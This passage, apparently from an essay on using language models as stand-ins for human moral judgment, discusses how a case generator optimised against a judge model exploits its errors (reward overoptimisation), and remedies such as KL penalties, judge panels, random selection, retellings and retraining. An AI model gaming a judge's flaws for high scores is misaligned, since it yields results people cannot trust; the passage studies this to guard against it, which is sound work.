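where π₀ is the original generator, π is the trained one and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the noisy-label version of Coste and colleagues' experiment, preventing overoptimisation of a single reward model took a β of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final gold score. With a panel that used the lowest score or penalised disagreement, a β of 0.01 was enough, at almost no cost. So the two remedies work well together, at least when a gold model takes the place of people.

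Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the penalty doesn't correct the judge's errors, and that moving away from the original system is desirable when it really improves the results. This is a serious drawback in a search for counterexamples, because a strong penalty could suppress the best cases along with the worst. A story like Transplant, with its matching organs and guaranteed secrecy, is probably far from what a generator would normally write.

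To decide when to stop, the philosopher can survey people at intervals or, more cheaply, monitor the scores of a second model that plays no part in the search. The second model should be trained differently from the judge. Eisenstein and colleagues detected less exploitation when they scored their results with a model trained on the same preferences as the judges than when they used a general model not trained on those preferences.

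Another option is to choose at random among the good cases instead of taking the best one. Choosing at random from the top 5% makes any case at most twenty times as likely to be chosen as it would be without selection, whereas a best-of-10,000 search can make it 10,000 times as likely. In the earlier example, both stand-ins correlate with people at .89, but one makes moderate errors everywhere and the other is perfect except for a few enormous errors. The figures below show how objectionable people find the chosen acts, in standard deviations above average.

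| How the philosopher picks ten acts | Moderate errors | A few enormous errors |
|---|---|---|
| The ten highest scores | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| At random from the top 5% | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Random choice therefore helps a little when the stand-in makes rare, enormous errors, but makes the results much worse when the stand-in doesn't make them. If people are going to check every case, the philosopher could send them some cases chosen at random and some not.

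### Does the verdict survive a retelling?

Asking the stand-in about the same case in several ways takes little compute and should remove counterexamples that depend on an accident of wording. The retellings need to be quite different. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment with everyday quarrels, 37.9% of the dilemmas kept their verdict through trivial edits but changed it when the story was told from a different point of view. The instructions should vary too. Prompt formats that asked for one of a fixed set of verdicts agreed with each other only 67.6% of the time. All three formats tested, including one with no instructions, gave the same verdict only 35.7% of the time.

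Reversing the question can cancel a bias towards one answer. Suppose people split evenly over an act, and a model that leans towards "no" gives a 30% chance of "yes" whether the question is "Is this permissible?" or "Is this wrong?". The first answer implies a permissibility of 0.3 and the second implies 0.7, so the average is 0.5, which matches people. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly presented each pair of replies in both orders when they asked a model to compare them. Reversing the question does not remove the bias towards inaction. Rewriting the case so that inaction kills the one person would remove it, but only by changing the moral question.

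If half of the false finds in the running example and a tenth of the real ones failed a set of retellings, people would have 416 cases to check instead of 680, and 41% of them would be real instead of 28%. The half and the tenth are guesses.

Retelling can't remove an error that the model makes consistently, and steady ratings don't show that the model is accurate. GPT-4o-mini rated the honest marathon runner ten times with a standard deviation of only 0.02 points, but its average was about five points below people's, one of its worst mistakes. Its ratings of the mosquito varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.6, but were still far too harsh.

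Retelling can also introduce errors. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had people check rewritten posts, and 94% passed every test, including one for unintended changes. That rate is good enough for everyday disputes, but a rewrite of Transplant that dropped the promise of secrecy would ruin the case. And if the philosopher rewards the generator for cases that survive retelling, it may learn to write cases that the model misjudges in every version.

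### Does retraining close the gap or move it?

Once people have checked the 680 flagged cases, the philosopher has 490 examples of the stand-in's mistakes. An obvious next step is to train the stand-in on them or, if it is a commercial model that can't be retrained, to put some of the corrected cases in its prompt. Training on corrections may help, since Delphi's designers halved one kind of error by adding corrected answers to its training data. Gao and colleagues' formula also implies that fresh labels delay overoptimisation, though each further round helps less.

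General training as a judge seems to be a poor substitute for corrections of this kind. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three open-weight models to judge replies, but the models' average accuracy rose only from 61.3% to 62.0%, and the correlation between their errors fell from .17 to .15. The training didn't target mistakes found by a search, and training that does might work better.

The corrections may be one-sided. If the search covers only acts that the principle permits, then every mistake in the 680 cases is one where the stand-in was too harsh. The set contains no cases that the stand-in wrongly accepted, because it never flagged them. Training on this set could simply make the stand-in more lenient. Suppose its rate of false alarms falls from 5% to 1%, but it now misses 30% of real conflicts instead of 5%. The search would then find 140 real counterexamples instead of 190, even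 though people would confirm 59% of the flagged cases, up from 28%. Adding a random sample of unflagged cases to the training data should reduce this problem, and the philosopher needs that sample anyway to look for missed counterexamples.

The philosopher can't safely test the stand-in on the same human answers used to retrain it. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the model hasn't learned from the surveyed cases, since a model that had memorised them would appear to have no bias to correct. The philosopher can set some answers aside for testing. Alternatively, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a way to use one small set of answers for both training and testing while keeping the conclusions valid, and shows that it gives more precise results than splitting the set.

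Whether retraining closes the gap depends on how many weaknesses the stand-in has. Several rounds might fix most of them if there are only a few, such as harsh verdicts on acts described in the language of cruelty, but if there are a great many, a generator that learns from its scores will find another each time. No study of moral stand-ins has settled this. A philosopher could test it by keeping the principle fixed and surveying new people on a random sample of each round's finds. The gap is closing if the share of real conflicts rises from round to round and surveys of unflagged cases don't find more missed conflicts. If the share stays at about 28% while the mistakes change from harmless acts in cruel language to, for example, injuries that everyone had agreed to, retraining has only replaced one kind of mistake with another.
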